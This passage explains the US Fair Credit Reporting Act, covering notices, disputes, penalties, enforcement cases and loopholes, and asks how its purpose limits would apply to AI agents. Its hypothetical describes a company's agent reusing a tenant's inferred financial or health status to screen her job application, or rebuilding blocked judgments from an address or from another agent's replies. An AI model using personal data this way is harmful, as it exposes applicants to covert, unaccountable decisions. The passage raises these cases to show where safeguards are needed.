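Before rejecting Dana's application even partly because of the report, the company must send Dana a copy of it and a description of Dana's rights. The Act doesn't specify how long the company must then wait, but Dana may have a chance to point out a mistake while the job is still open, which is more useful than proving it afterwards.

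After the rejection, the company must send an adverse action notice under section 1681m of the U.S. Code. The notice tells Dana:

- that the company has taken an adverse action;
- which agency supplied the report, and how to contact it;
- that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it;
- that Dana can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it;
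- any credit score the company used, with the main factors that lowered it.

Landlords, lenders and insurers must send this notice too, but only employers have to provide a copy of the report in advance. The notice is required even if the report was only part of the reason for the decision.

Adverse action covers more than refusals. If the lease report led the property company to ask Dana for a deposit of two months' rent instead of one, the company would have to give Dana a notice. Lenders have a similar duty when they approve a loan but, because of a report, offer materially worse terms than a substantial share of their customers can get.

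Unless the company used a credit score, its notice need not include which information in the report mattered or how much. If the company breaks the law and sends no notice, the applicant may know as little as a rejected applicant did in the 1960s.

### What people can check and correct

An applicant who suspects that a notice is missing can ask the agency for the names of those who obtained their reports. Section 1681g of the U.S. Code, *Disclosures to consumers*, requires an agency to show people the information in their file and, in most cases, where it came from. The agency must also name everyone who obtained a report on them in the past year, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. Section 1681j lets someone who has received an adverse action notice see their file for free if they ask within 60 days.

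Dana could use this list to discover that the property company had ordered reports, even if the company never sent a notice. But the list covers only reports that the agency provides. If the recruiter opened the old lease report in the company's own files, the agency would not know, so the list would not show it.

People can also dispute what is in their file. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the agency to reinvestigate a disputed item at no charge. The 1996 amendments gave the agency 30 days to do this and five more days to send the result in writing. The agency must correct what is wrong and remove what it can't verify.

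A consumer reporting agency does not have to remove negative information that is accurate and recent enough to report. So the dispute procedure would be little help if the recruiter rejected Dana because of late rent payments that really happened. Dana would have to rely on the rule against using the report for a purpose the recruiter had not certified.

### When information expires

Section 1681c of the U.S. Code limits how long a credit reporting agency can report negative information about a person. The agency must generally leave out bankruptcies after ten years and most other negative items, such as debts in collection, after seven. Lawsuits, judgments and arrest records can stay longer if the statute of limitations has not run out, and criminal convictions can stay indefinitely.

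The seven- and ten-year limits restrict what an agency can put in a report, but don't require it to delete old items from its files. They also depend on what the report is for. They don't apply to reports for loans or life insurance of $150,000 or more, or for jobs that pay $75,000 or more. An agency would have to leave an eight-year-old collection account out of a report for a $60,000 job, but could include it in one for a $90,000 job.

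Congress set these amounts in 1996, when it raised the salary threshold from $20,000. It has not adjusted them for inflation since, so the exemption covers more ordinary jobs as wages rise.

Agencies can reuse opinions about a person for a much shorter time than they can reuse records. Some agencies interview neighbours, friends or associates about a person's character and way of life, and the Act calls the result an investigative consumer report. Under section 1681l of the U.S. Code, an agency may not repeat negative information from such a report in a later one unless it received the information within the past three months or verifies it again. Public records are exempt.

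This time limit fits an agent's inferences better than any other in the Act. A judgment such as "in financial trouble" resembles an acquaintance's impression more than a court record, and it can stop being true within weeks. The rule lets the agency keep the impression but requires it to check again before using it.

### Penalties for misuse

A person can sue anyone who violates the Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance*, a company that willfully violates it owes the person either their actual losses or between $100 and $1,000. The court can add punitive damages, and a person who wins also recovers legal costs. An individual who knowingly obtains a report without a permissible purpose owes at least $1,000 to the person the report is about and at least $1,000 to the agency that supplied it.

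Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for negligent noncompliance*, whoever carelessly violates the law owes the affected person only their actual losses and legal costs. Dana might find it hard to prove a loss from a misused report, since the company could say it would have chosen another applicant anyway. For willful violations, the fixed sums that Congress added in 1996 let people sue without proving a loss.

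Fixed sums can also encourage lawsuits over violations that hurt no one. After Congress banned merchants from printing card expiry dates on receipts, people filed hundreds of lawsuits under the Act against merchants who had shortened the card number correctly but left the date. In 2008 Congress found that none of these suits alleged harm to anyone's identity and protected merchants from claims that such past violations were willful.

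Anyone who knowingly and willfully obtains information from an agency under false pretences can go to prison for up to two years, as can an agency employee who deliberately gives information from the files to someone with no right to it. The FTC and other government bodies can also take violators to court.

The Act's time limits for suing favour violators who hide what they did. A person has to sue within two years of discovering a violation or five years of the violation itself, whichever ends sooner. Someone who learns after six years that an employer misused a report can no longer sue under the Act.

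### When the report is a score

Dana's complaint is about an inference, and the Act covers inferences as well as facts. Its definition of a consumer report includes "any information" bearing on the listed characteristics, including character and general reputation, which are matters of judgment. A business that evaluates information can be an agency, as can one that assembles it.

Other parts of the Act confirm this. Section 1681c of the U.S. Code has a rule for any consumer report that contains a "credit score or any other risk score or predictor". FTC staff also generally treat lists that rate how well people pay their bills as consumer reports. An older interpretation exempted lists that identified people by a code, such as their Social Security number, until someone decoded them. The staff dropped this exemption in 2011 because such codes can now reveal who a person is.

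The Act defines a credit score as a number or category from a statistical tool or model that a lender uses to predict credit behaviour, such as default. When an agency supplies a score to a lender deciding on a loan, the lender may use it only for the purpose it certified, as with a list of past payments.

But people have weaker rights to examine a score than to examine the facts behind it, as section 1681g of the U.S. Code shows:

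- The agency can leave scores and other predictors out when it shows people their files.
- People can request a credit score separately, for a reasonable fee. They receive the range of possible scores and generally up to four factors that lowered theirs, but the score may differ from the one a lender used.
- An agency that distributes another company's credit scores doesn't have to explain them further or handle disputes about them. It only has to say how to contact the company that developed them.

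The right to request a score also covers only credit scores. A score that predicts whether Dana will be a reliable tenant doesn't fit the definition, because it isn't a lender's prediction of credit behaviour. If a screening company sold this score to the property company, the property company could use it only for the lease, but these provisions would not entitle Dana to see it. A job applicant is better off, because an employer must send them a copy of the report, including any score in it, before rejecting them.

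If the property company's own agent concludes from the company's own records that Dana is in financial trouble, the judgment may fall outside the Act, which excludes a company's information about its own dealings with a consumer.

### What each part controls

The FCRA does not rely on one rule to keep information within its purpose. Its main parts apply at different points, from the order to the years after the decision:

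| Part of the Act | What it controls | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| List of purposes | Access | An agency supplies reports only for listed purposes |
| Certification and verification | Access and use | The user states its purpose and promises no other use, and the agency checks new users |
| Ban on uncertified use | Use | The user keeps to the purpose it certified |
| Employer duties | Access and knowledge | The applicant gives permission first and sees the report before a rejection |
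| Adverse action notice | Knowledge | The user tells the person that a report counted against them |
| File and list of recipients | Knowledge | The agency shows people their information and who obtained it |
| Disputes | Accuracy | The agency investigates again and corrects errors |
| Age limits | Duration | The agency leaves old negative items out of most reports |
| Liability | Access and use | Violators pay damages, and some face prison |

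The Act places no general limit on what information an agency may gather or how long the agency may keep it. An agency may hold a large file on Dana as long as it is careful about what it releases and to whom. Congress chose this approach partly because it regarded credit reporting as vital to commerce.

Access to a report is the easiest to control because the agency is a separate business from the lender or employer that wants it. The agency can question an order, refuse it, and record what it supplied. Once the report arrives, the limit on use depends mainly on the recipient keeping its promise, and nobody routinely checks who inside the company opens the file. An agent that serves both a company's leasing office and its recruiters works entirely on the recipient's side, where the Act's controls are weakest.

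## How has the permissible-purpose rule been enforced?

Courts have upheld the permissible-purpose rule, but the government has rarely enforced it, and then usually through settlements. According to a 2011 FTC staff report, the agency brought 87 actions under all provisions of the Act in the law's first 40 years. The permissible-purpose cases typically involve reports that reached outsiders with no right to them. None of the leading cases involved a landlord or employer who ordered a report for one decision and then reused it for another, as the recruiter in Dana's case might.

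Early violators also risked little money. Until 1996 the FTC could not seek civil penalties under the Act, so it settled permissible-purpose cases with the credit bureaus Trans Union, TRW and Equifax without penalties. The 1996 amendments allowed penalties of up to $2,500 for each knowing violation, if the violations formed a pattern.

The table lists leading cases since 2001, with the sections of the U.S. Code that each involved.

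| Case | What the company did | Rules at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans Union (FTC, court ruling in 2001) | Sold marketers lists of people chosen by their credit records | Supply reports only for listed purposes, and check customers' purposes (1681b, 1681e) | Order to stop |
| ChoicePoint (FTC, 2006) | Sold reports to identity thieves posing as businesses | Same | $10 million penalty, $5 million for consumers |
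| Equifax (FTC, 2012) | Sold lists of people behind on their mortgages to a firm that resold some | Same, plus the general ban on unfair practices | $393,000 |
| Direct Lending Source (FTC, 2012) | Bought those lists and resold some for marketing | Obtain reports only for listed purposes, and name the end user (1681b, 1681e) | $1.2 million penalty |
| Spokeo (FTC, 2012) | Marketed online profiles to recruiters | Check customers' purposes, ensure accuracy, notify users of their duties (1681e) | $800,000 penalty |
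| Clarity Services (CFPB, 2015) | Ordered reports to make sales presentations | Obtain reports only for listed purposes, and investigate disputes (1681b, 1681i) | $8 million penalty |
| Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder (FTC, 2023) | Sold background reports without controlling who bought them | Purpose, accuracy and disputes (1681b, 1681e, 1681i) | $5.8 million penalty |
| Acima (CFPB, filed 2024) | Allegedly used credit lists to advertise leases | Obtain reports only for listed purposes (1681b) | CFPB dropped the case in March 2025 |

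Trans Union litigated its case to a judgment. The companies that paid did so in settlements, so the agencies' descriptions of their conduct were never tested at trial.

### A list of names can be a report

Trans Union sold marketers lists of names and addresses. The buyers didn't see anyone's balance or payment history, but Trans Union had used its credit files to choose the names. A list might contain only people with a car loan, or only people with two or more mortgages.

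The FTC argued that selecting people for a list itself conveyed credit information, because anyone who bought the list knew that each person on it had at least two credit accounts and met the list's other criteria (*Trans Union Corporation, Petitioner v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, D.C. Circuit 1996). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that target marketing was not a permissible purpose. But it sent the case back for a trial on whether the lists were consumer reports, which was a disputed question of fact (FTC, 2000).

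After the trial, the FTC ruled against Trans Union again, and in April 2001 the same court upheld the decision. Trans Union had also claimed that the ban violated its right to free speech. According to the FTC, the court replied that the government had a substantial interest in protecting the privacy of credit information. Trans Union then had to stop the sales within ten days. The case had taken nine years, and for most of that time the company could continue them.

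The ruling matters for inferences because it covers judgments that nobody writes down. If an agent left everyone it considered short of money off a shortlist of job applicants, the shortlist would reveal something about the people on it, just as Trans Union's lists did.

### Selling to customers without a purpose

ChoicePoint, a data broker near Atlanta, sold personal information to more than 50,000 businesses. Some of its customers were identity thieves who had lied about their credentials, much as the journalist with the invented company had lied to credit bureaus in the 1960s. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint approved them despite obvious warning signs, such as rented mailboxes given as business addresses and applications for several supposedly separate companies faxed from public machines.

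The FTC later reported that the sales exposed the financial records of more than 163,000 people and led to at least 800 cases of identity theft. The settlement required ChoicePoint to visit some customers' premises and to audit how customers used its reports. The duty to audit use goes further than the Act. The settlement also required an outside auditor to assess ChoicePoint's security every two years until 2026.

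Between 2008 and early 2010, Equifax sold prescreened lists, which name people who meet criteria chosen by a lender. These lists may be used only to make firm offers of credit or insurance. Equifax knew who bought the lists but did not always know where the information went next. The FTC alleged that Direct Lending Source and its affiliates resold lists to businesses that pitched loan modification and debt relief to people in financial distress. Law enforcement had been investigating some of these businesses.

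Equifax allegedly learned that Direct Lending was breaking its rules on prescreening, failed to investigate properly and kept selling the company lists of consumers. Equifax paid $393,000 over the sale of more than 17,000 lists, or at most about $23 a list. The lists covered millions of people and included credit scores and whether someone was 30, 60 or 90 days late on a mortgage.

### Disclaimers do not change the purpose

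Spokeo compiled profiles from social networks and hundreds of other sources. The profiles could include a person's hobbies, religion and photographs. The FTC alleged that from 2008 to 2010 Spokeo sold subscriptions to recruiters as a screening tool, with the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume". That made it a consumer reporting agency, but it had none of the required safeguards.

In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms of service to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency. But it did nothing about the users who had already signed up, according to the IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals.

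Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder also relied on disclaimers while advertising to employers and landlords. The FTC alleged that they bought search ads for phrases such as "best background check for landlords". Instant Checkmate had settled a similar case in 2014, when the FTC accused it of failing to make sure its customers had permissible purposes. The first order evidently did not fix the problem, so the 2023 order requires both companies to review regularly whether any part of their business operates as a consumer reporting agency.

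A company that sells judgments about people to recruiters can't avoid the rule by adding a disclaimer that says "not for employment decisions." The rule is harder to apply to a supplier that really doesn't expect its judgments to be used for employment decisions.

### Taking reports without a purpose

Clarity Services sold reports to payday lenders. To win new clients, it took lists of a lender's past loan applicants and showed the lender what Clarity's data would have revealed about them. Lenders sometimes run this kind of analysis with old, anonymized data, but for some presentations Clarity ordered current reports with the applicants' identities attached, according to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Clarity Services, Inc., and Timothy Ranney* (2015). It ordered more than 190,000 for a single presentation, despite its staff's objections.

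No lender had asked for these reports, and neither Clarity nor its prospective client had a permissible purpose. Clarity was itself a consumer reporting agency, so it could not credibly claim that it didn't know the rule. The $8 million penalty also covered Clarity's refusal to investigate many disputes, so it is impossible to say how much of it was for the misuse.

The case against Acima shows that a violation can depend on how a purpose is defined. Acima paid shops for goods such as mattresses and televisions, and customers paid Acima back in instalments under what it called a lease. The CFPB (2024) alleged that between 2015 and 2019 Acima used prescreened lists to send marketing to hundreds of thousands of people. If the leases were credit, these mailings could have counted as offers of credit. The CFPB therefore claimed a purpose violation only in the alternative, arguing that if Acima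 was right that its leases were not credit, it had no permissible purpose for using the lists.

No court decided the question. The CFPB dismissed the case with prejudice in March 2025, so it can't bring the same claims again. The judge had not yet ruled on Acima's request to throw the case out (Kuehn, Nicholls and Sarvadi, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulatory Update—2025*, 2026). The dismissal followed the change of presidential administration and is not evidence of whether the allegations were sound.

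### Private lawsuits

Private plaintiffs can sue even when the agencies do nothing, and each person can recover $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation. If Clarity's 190,000 reports each concerned a different person, and a court found the violation willful, the minimum damages in a class action covering all of them would be $19 million, more than twice the CFPB's penalty.

The Supreme Court explained what "willful" means in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007). Safeco, an insurer, had sent no adverse action notices to new customers who paid higher premiums because of their credit reports. It argued that a first quote can't be an "increase" under the Act. The Court held that willful violations include reckless ones, but that a company isn't reckless if its reading of the Act, though wrong, was objectively reasonable. Safeco had not acted willfully, because its reading had some basis in the text and neither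 the appeals courts nor the FTC had given clear guidance against it.

Plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, which requires a concrete injury. In the leading case, *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued Spokeo over a profile that wrongly described him as a married, well-off man with children and a graduate degree. MediaPost's *Consumer Seeks To Revive Lawsuit Against Spokeo* recounts that critics were attacking the company at the time for giving people no chance to correct mistakes. The Supreme Court held that breaking the Act is not in itself a concrete injury, since a wrong postcode, for instance, might harm nobody. It returned the case to the appeals court, which decided that Robins did have standing.

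*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied this requirement to every member of a class. TransUnion had compared only first and last names and flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court allowed those people to recover damages for the false flags. Nobody outside TransUnion had seen the flags on the other 6,332. The Court compared them to someone insulted in a letter that stays in the writer's desk drawer, and did not allow them to recover damages for the flags.

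A person can have standing to sue over a purpose violation even if the report is accurate. In *Nayab v. Capital One* (2019), a federal appeals court in California held that obtaining someone's credit report for a purpose the law doesn't list invades their privacy and is a concrete injury. It also held that a plaintiff can sue without knowing the company's real purpose, as long as they state facts that make an unlisted purpose plausible. The company then has to show that it had a permitted one.

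### Why secret misuse is hard to sue over

The plaintiff in *Nayab* found Capital One's requests listed on her credit report. Dana would find no such entry if a recruiter opened the old lease report in the property company's files, and a company that secretly misuses a report is unlikely to send an adverse action notice.

Suppose Dana finds out anyway, perhaps from a former employee. The company holds the evidence of what the recruiter read, and Dana has to show an injury. A lost job is clearly a concrete injury, but if Dana can't connect it to the report, the company will argue that the report did no more harm than the letter in the drawer. Dana might reply that reading the report for the wrong purpose was itself an invasion of privacy. That argument is less certain to succeed when the report never left the company that lawfully ordered it.

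The small amount at stake is another obstacle. Few lawyers will spend months on a claim worth $1,000 unless they can represent a large group or expect the court to award their costs. A group is easy to define when a company has ordered thousands of reports for one marketing campaign, but much harder to define when individual recruiters have looked at individual files.

Despite these obstacles, federal consumer protection suits reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting cases, according to figures from the legal analytics company Lex Machina in Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. But credit reporting suits may concern accuracy, disputes or missing notices as well as purpose, so the increase doesn't mean people are discovering more misuse.

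### The CFPB's guidance and its withdrawal

In 2022 the CFPB published an advisory opinion that applied the purpose rule to reports about the wrong person. A landlord considering Dana's application has a permissible purpose for a report on Dana, but not on someone else with the same name. A screening company that matches records by name alone and includes a stranger's records may therefore violate the purpose rule as well as the accuracy rule. The company also can't send reports on several people as "possible matches", and a disclaimer that the match may be wrong doesn't excuse it.

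In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew this opinion along with almost all its other guidance on the Act. It also abandoned a proposed rule on data brokers. The Act did not change, and the court rulings against Trans Union still stand.

The withdrawal may still affect private suits because of *Safeco*. A company that sends out "possible matches" can now argue more easily that it read the Act reasonably than it could in 2023, when companies had been warned in an official opinion that this was unlawful. This matters most for new products, on which there are few court decisions.

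Federal agencies still plan to enforce the Act. Pozza, Scott and Barlow (2025), in *Compliance Steps To Take As FCRA Enforcement Widens*, report that in September 2025 a senior FTC official named it among the laws the agency would enforce. An internal CFPB memo that year also listed as a priority the information that lenders and others supply to credit bureaus. But both agencies said they would concentrate on demonstrable harm to consumers. That favours cases about errors, because someone refused a loan over a wrong entry can show harm, while someone whose report was read for a purpose the Act doesn't permit often can't.

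The cases still open in 2026 fit this pattern. The CFPB's suit against Experian, which Kuehn and colleagues describe as ongoing in their spring 2026 survey, is about how Experian handles disputes. The large Equifax class action that reached a settlement in August is about incorrect scores.

State attorneys general can also enforce the Act, and they don't have to follow federal priorities. But states may have less freedom to pass stricter laws. In July 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck down a CFPB rule on medical debt and suggested in passing that the Act overrides state laws that keep such debt out of credit reports.

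### Do accuracy failures cost more?

The Equifax settlement suggests that companies pay more for accuracy failures than for purpose failures. A coding error caused Equifax to send out wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022. *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (Manins, 2026) reports that the company agreed to pay $100 million to about 4 million people, subject to a judge's approval. The plaintiffs' lawyers called it by far the largest class settlement under the Act. Equifax denies breaking the law.

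But some large payments have concerned purpose:

| Accuracy | Amount | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax scores, class action (2026) | $100 million | Trans Union marketing lists, class action (2008) | $75 million |
| TransUnion tenant screening, FTC and CFPB (2023) | $15 million | Vivint, FTC (2021) | $20 million |
| Two employment screening companies, CFPB (2015) | $13 million | ChoicePoint, FTC (2006) | $15 million |

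The Trans Union class action followed the FTC's case over the same kind of marketing lists. It led to a $75 million fund in 2008 and free credit monitoring. Vivint, a home security company, settled allegations that its salespeople had used strangers' credit reports to get customers approved for financing.

The agencies' accuracy cases are no larger. In 2023, TransUnion's tenant-screening business settled claims that it had listed the same eviction case several times and included sealed records (Smith and Bartholomew, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update—2024*, 2025). The 2015 case was based on the duty to ensure accuracy (Troutman Pepper Locke, *CFPB Imposes $13 Million FCRA Consent Order On Large Consumer Reporting Agencies*, 2015).

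Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they give no reason to think regulators punish accuracy failures more heavily than permissible-purpose violations. The difference is clearer in compensation per person, since the Equifax fund comes to $25 each before legal fees, while the Trans Union fund came to about 40 cents for each of roughly 190 million people.

Even $25 is only a quarter of the minimum damages for a willful violation. At $100 to $1,000 each, 4 million people could have claimed $400 million to $4 billion, but they would have had to prove that Equifax acted willfully. They had a big advantage over most victims of misuse because Equifax had publicly admitted the error.

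### Who discovered the misuse

In several cases, the company's public marketing revealed the conduct at issue. Trans Union sold its lists openly, Spokeo publicly pitched its service to recruiters, and Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder's search keywords became evidence against them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, complained to the FTC about Spokeo in 2010, pointing out that people had no way to learn who had looked at their profiles. According to Computerwoche, that complaint led to the FTC's investigation.

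ChoicePoint's failure came to light more slowly. Law enforcement had been sending the company subpoenas about fraudulent customers since 2001, but it did not tighten its checks or monitor its customers. Fox News reported that ChoicePoint discovered the breach more than four months before telling the public in February 2005. The company then informed more than 30,000 Californians that thieves had obtained their data, according to ABC News' *ChoicePoint Fraud Illustrates Identity Threat* (2006). TeachPrivacy argues that the FTC settlement was possible only because a law required companies to disclose breaches. EPIC, a privacy group, had also filed a complaint before the settlement, according to its announcement (EPIC, 2006).

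Clarity was caught because each time it ordered a report, the agency that supplied the report recorded an inquiry in the person's credit file. When Clarity's prospective client learned of these entries and asked about them, Clarity asked the agency to delete them. Clarity also had a policy of refusing to investigate when people disputed an inquiry in its own files. The VPLC (2015), a legal aid organization in Virginia, credits its 2014 class action with exposing the violations.

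These discoveries began when people outside the company noticed an advertisement, a breach notice or a log entry. None began with a rejected applicant tracing a decision back to a misused report. When an agent consults its own company's memory about Dana, it leaves no such evidence unless someone has built a log, and a log that the company can quietly delete would offer little protection.

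## What loopholes let information escape the permitted purposes?

Most of the loopholes in the FCRA are in its definitions. The list of permitted purposes applies only to consumer reports, so a company that keeps its information outside that definition can use it for purposes that aren't on the list. Some permitted purposes are also loopholes, because they cover uses the person never asked for. Consent is another, since companies can obtain it in fine print.

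The most important gap for AI agents is the exclusion for a company's own dealings with a person, because an agent draws many of its inferences from those dealings. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have closed or narrowed six of the eight main gaps, but not this one. The CFPB withdrew the proposal five months later.

### Uses the seller did not expect

The definition of a consumer report depends on purpose, so some sellers tell customers that the data is "not for FCRA use" and treat the sale as outside the Act.

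In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), Thomson Reuters avoided liability under the Fair Credit Reporting Act after requiring customers to promise not to use CLEAR, its online research service, for hiring. A Georgia state agency had looked up a job applicant on CLEAR, which wrongly showed a theft conviction. A federal appeals court in New York held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends to supply consumer reports. The applicant therefore had no claim against Thomson Reuters, even though an employer had used its data for a kind of decision the Act covers.

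*Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019) reached a similar result for software. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, and it licensed them a program for checking whether a loan met its standards. The program treated a couple's earlier short sale as a foreclosure. A federal appeals court in California held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, partly because its purpose was to help lenders sell it loans, not to supply reports.

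The intent test exists because a seller can't control everything its customers do. But a disclaimer alone doesn't always keep a seller outside the Act. In 2011 FTC staff said a seller should fall outside it only if the seller took reasonable steps to prevent covered uses and could not reasonably have anticipated them. The CFPB cites a 2005 ruling that ChoicePoint should have expected covered uses even though its contracts barred them. Regulators have looked at whether a seller screens its customers, how it advertises, and whether it audits what customers do with the data.

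Under the intent test, the Act's ban on unlisted uses protects only information that someone has collected, used or expected to use for a listed purpose. Suppose a data broker collects Dana's income for advertising, which isn't a listed purpose, and sells it to an advertiser. Since nobody has used the information or expected to use it for a listed purpose either, it isn't a consumer report and the ban doesn't apply to the sale.

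Brokers sell a lot of information on this basis, including lists with titles such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". Researchers funded by the US Military Academy bought the income, net worth and credit ratings of named service members, with almost no checks on who was buying.

The CFPB proposed treating information as a consumer report if anyone who received it, even through intermediaries, used it for a listed purpose, regardless of what the seller had expected. Under the proposal, information about credit history, credit scores, debt payments, and income or financial tier would also generally count as a consumer report, however it was used.

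The first change could be hard on careful sellers. In the CFPB's example, a company that sells people's travel preferences for marketing would be a consumer reporting agency if the buyer used them to decide on loans. The FTC staff's test is fairer to a seller that tried to prevent this use, but it leaves the loan applicants without the Act's protections.

A rule for agents would have the same weakness if it depended on what the agent expected when it stored a judgment. The property company's agent might save "in financial trouble" without any decision in mind. If the rule covered only judgments stored for hiring, the agent could later use this one to rank job applicants. The rule therefore must apply both when the agent stores a judgment and when it uses one.

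### A company's own dealings and its affiliates

Section 1681a of the U.S. Code excludes reports that contain only information about transactions or experiences between the person and the company making the report. Without this exclusion, a shop that regularly told a credit bureau how its customers paid might itself become a consumer reporting agency.

Companies under common ownership can also share this information with one another. They can share other information, such as details from an application, if they first tell the person clearly and give them a chance to opt out. Medical information shared between affiliates generally doesn't qualify for either exclusion.

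The Act lets people opt out of marketing that an affiliate bases on shared information, but it doesn't let them stop an affiliate from using a company's own experience with them in a hiring decision. If a sister company rejects Dana for a job because of the property company's rent records, the Act doesn't require it to notify her.

| What happens to information about Dana | Does the list of purposes apply? |
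|---|---|
| A recruiter reads the agent's judgment, drawn from the company's own rent and repair records | No, because the company has not supplied a report to anyone else |
| The company sends Dana's rent history to a sister company that is hiring | No, because affiliates may share it |
| The company sends the sister company comments from Dana's former landlord | Not if Dana was told clearly and could opt out first |
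| The company tells an unrelated landlord how Dana paid the rent | No, because it is reporting only its own dealings |
| A recruiter reads a report that the company bought from a screening company | Yes |

The word "solely" limits the exclusion. If the agent combines the rent records with comments from Dana's former landlord, its judgment no longer concerns only the company's own dealings. It is also debatable whether "probably unwell", a conclusion about Dana's health, describes a transaction or experience. These arguments don't help Dana much unless the company sends the judgment elsewhere, because a business becomes a consumer reporting agency only by supplying reports to third parties.

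This was a smaller problem when a company's records were in separate offices. A recruiter in 1970 would have had to find the rent ledger, read it and draw a conclusion. An agent that serves both offices can do this in seconds, without anyone asking it to. The exclusions are part of the statute, so only Congress can remove them. The CFPB's proposal would only have restated them with minor changes in wording.

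### Names and addresses from credit files

A credit file includes identifying details such as a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, which the industry calls credit header data. FTC staff say these details generally fall outside the definition of a consumer report, citing a 1993 settlement with TRW and the FTC's 2000 decision against Trans Union. If the details came from a bank, a separate financial privacy law restricts passing them on.

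An address usually reveals less about a person's finances than a payment history does. Businesses use addresses and other identifying details to verify customers and prevent fraud, but stalkers and identity thieves can use them too. The CFPB proposed treating these details as a consumer report if a consumer reporting agency had collected them at least partly to prepare such a report. Agencies could still have supplied them for fraud checks connected with a permitted purpose, such as a loan or rental application.

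An agent can use identifying details to find other information. Suppose the company blocks its recruitment agent from reading judgments about tenants but lets it see names and addresses. Dana's job application gives an address in one of the company's buildings. The agent can use that address to find Dana's rent account and repair log, and then make the blocked judgment again. To prevent this, the company would also have to restrict which records the agent can look up with an address.

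### Data about groups

Credit bureaus also sell data with the names removed, or averages for households and neighbourhoods. Sellers can argue that such data isn't about any particular consumer. Removing names protects people in many statistical uses, such as a study of how often tenants in a city pay late.

The protection is weaker when the group is small or the buyer uses the average to judge one member. If Dana lives alone, the household average is Dana's own figure. If Dana shares a building with three other tenants and the four average two late payments each, their total is eight. Anyone who knows the other three tenants' figures can subtract them from that total to get Dana's.

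The CFPB offered three alternative tests to close this gap. According to Kuehn and colleagues, they included whether someone could link the data to a person, whether the data informed decisions about specific people, and whether it led to someone being identified. The test based on decisions would be the most useful for an agent. "Tenants in Building C often pay late" names nobody, but the agent can still hold it against Dana, who lives there, when Dana applies for a job. A test based only on whether the data led someone to identify Dana would miss this, because the company already knows who Dana is.

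### Advertising without handing over the report

The Act restricts when an agency may "furnish" a report. If an agency uses its own files to choose the audience for a client's advertisement and delivers the advertisement itself, it can argue that it furnishes nothing because the client never receives the data. According to Kuehn and colleagues, the CFPB was concerned about agencies selecting people by income, credit score, education and use of available credit.

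This arrangement exposes less information than the lists Trans Union sold, but it uses credit files for marketing, which is generally not a permitted purpose. If a lender advertises only to people with low credit scores and Dana replies, the lender can still infer that Dana's score is low. The CFPB would have treated an agency as furnishing a report whenever it helped a client use the report for the client's financial gain, even if the agency never transferred the report to the client.

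Agents can create the same gap by answering questions for one another. The recruitment agent might ask the leasing agent, "Would you interview this person?" and receive only "no". A filter for personal details would find none in the reply, but the judgment about Dana's finances would still have affected the hiring decision. A purpose limit has to cover answers that depend on a restricted judgment as well as copies of the judgment itself.

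### Offers nobody asked for

The Act allows agencies to supply prescreened lists without the permission of the people listed if the buyer makes each person a firm offer, meaning one it will honour if the person still meets the criteria for the list. People can opt out of the lists. The idea is that someone who gives up some privacy at least gets an offer they can accept.

Mortgage "trigger leads" show how one permitted use can lead to another. When a homebuyer applies for a mortgage, the lender orders a credit report. The bureau can then sell competing lenders the new information that this person is looking for a mortgage.

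Because of trigger leads, people who applied for a mortgage could for several years expect a flood of marketing calls and texts, according to *Mortgage Lending*, an October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The evidence that trigger leads help people compare loans, as supporters argue, appears thin. *Mortgage Trigger Leads After HPPA* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, reports that the GAO found the leads had helped at most 3.5% of homebuyers.

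Congress has narrowed this gap. Under the Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in March 2026, a bureau can sell a mortgage trigger lead only to a company that makes a firm offer and also has the person's authorization or an existing relationship with them, such as servicing their current mortgage. The law doesn't cover other prescreened lists. The CFPB's 2024 proposal did not restate the prescreening rules.

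A request to an agent can itself reveal information about the person making it. When Dana asks for a payment plan, the property company's agent might start a second task, such as offering Dana a loan through a partner. The agent can do this from the request alone, without any stored judgment about Dana. A purpose limit should therefore cover the fact that Dana made the request as well as what the agent concludes from it.

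### Transactions the person did not start

The permitted purpose of legitimate business need depends on whether the consumer initiated the transaction, which can be hard to decide. In *Bultemeyer v. CenturyLink Incorporated*, the judge had the parties argue separately over whether the customer had initiated a transaction and whether CenturyLink had a legitimate purpose for checking her credit.

Courts may also excuse mistakes. Burr & Forman's *Wisconsin District Court Dismisses FCRA Claim After Bank Mistakenly Accessed Consumer’s Credit* describes a man who discovered that the bank Synchrony had opened an account in his name. The bank asked the bureaus to remove the account, but the credit check stayed on his file. The court dismissed his claim.

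The CFPB would have defined when a consumer reporting agency has reason to believe that a consumer initiated a transaction, and stated that the permitted purpose for such transactions does not cover marketing. Kuehn and colleagues note that the definition followed long-standing FTC guidance, so it would have changed little for companies already complying with it.

A larger dispute concerns the separate item on credit. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Flitter, Milz and colleagues (2026) describe what happened to their client Eva Migliore, an elderly woman in New Jersey. In October 2022 a salesman came to her door and offered her free solar panels. He then allegedly created an email address with two letters of her surname swapped, applied for a loan in her name and forged her signature. The lender and its finance partner obtained her credit reports that day. She learned of the loan,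 which required payments of almost $100,000 over 25 years, only after the panels were installed.

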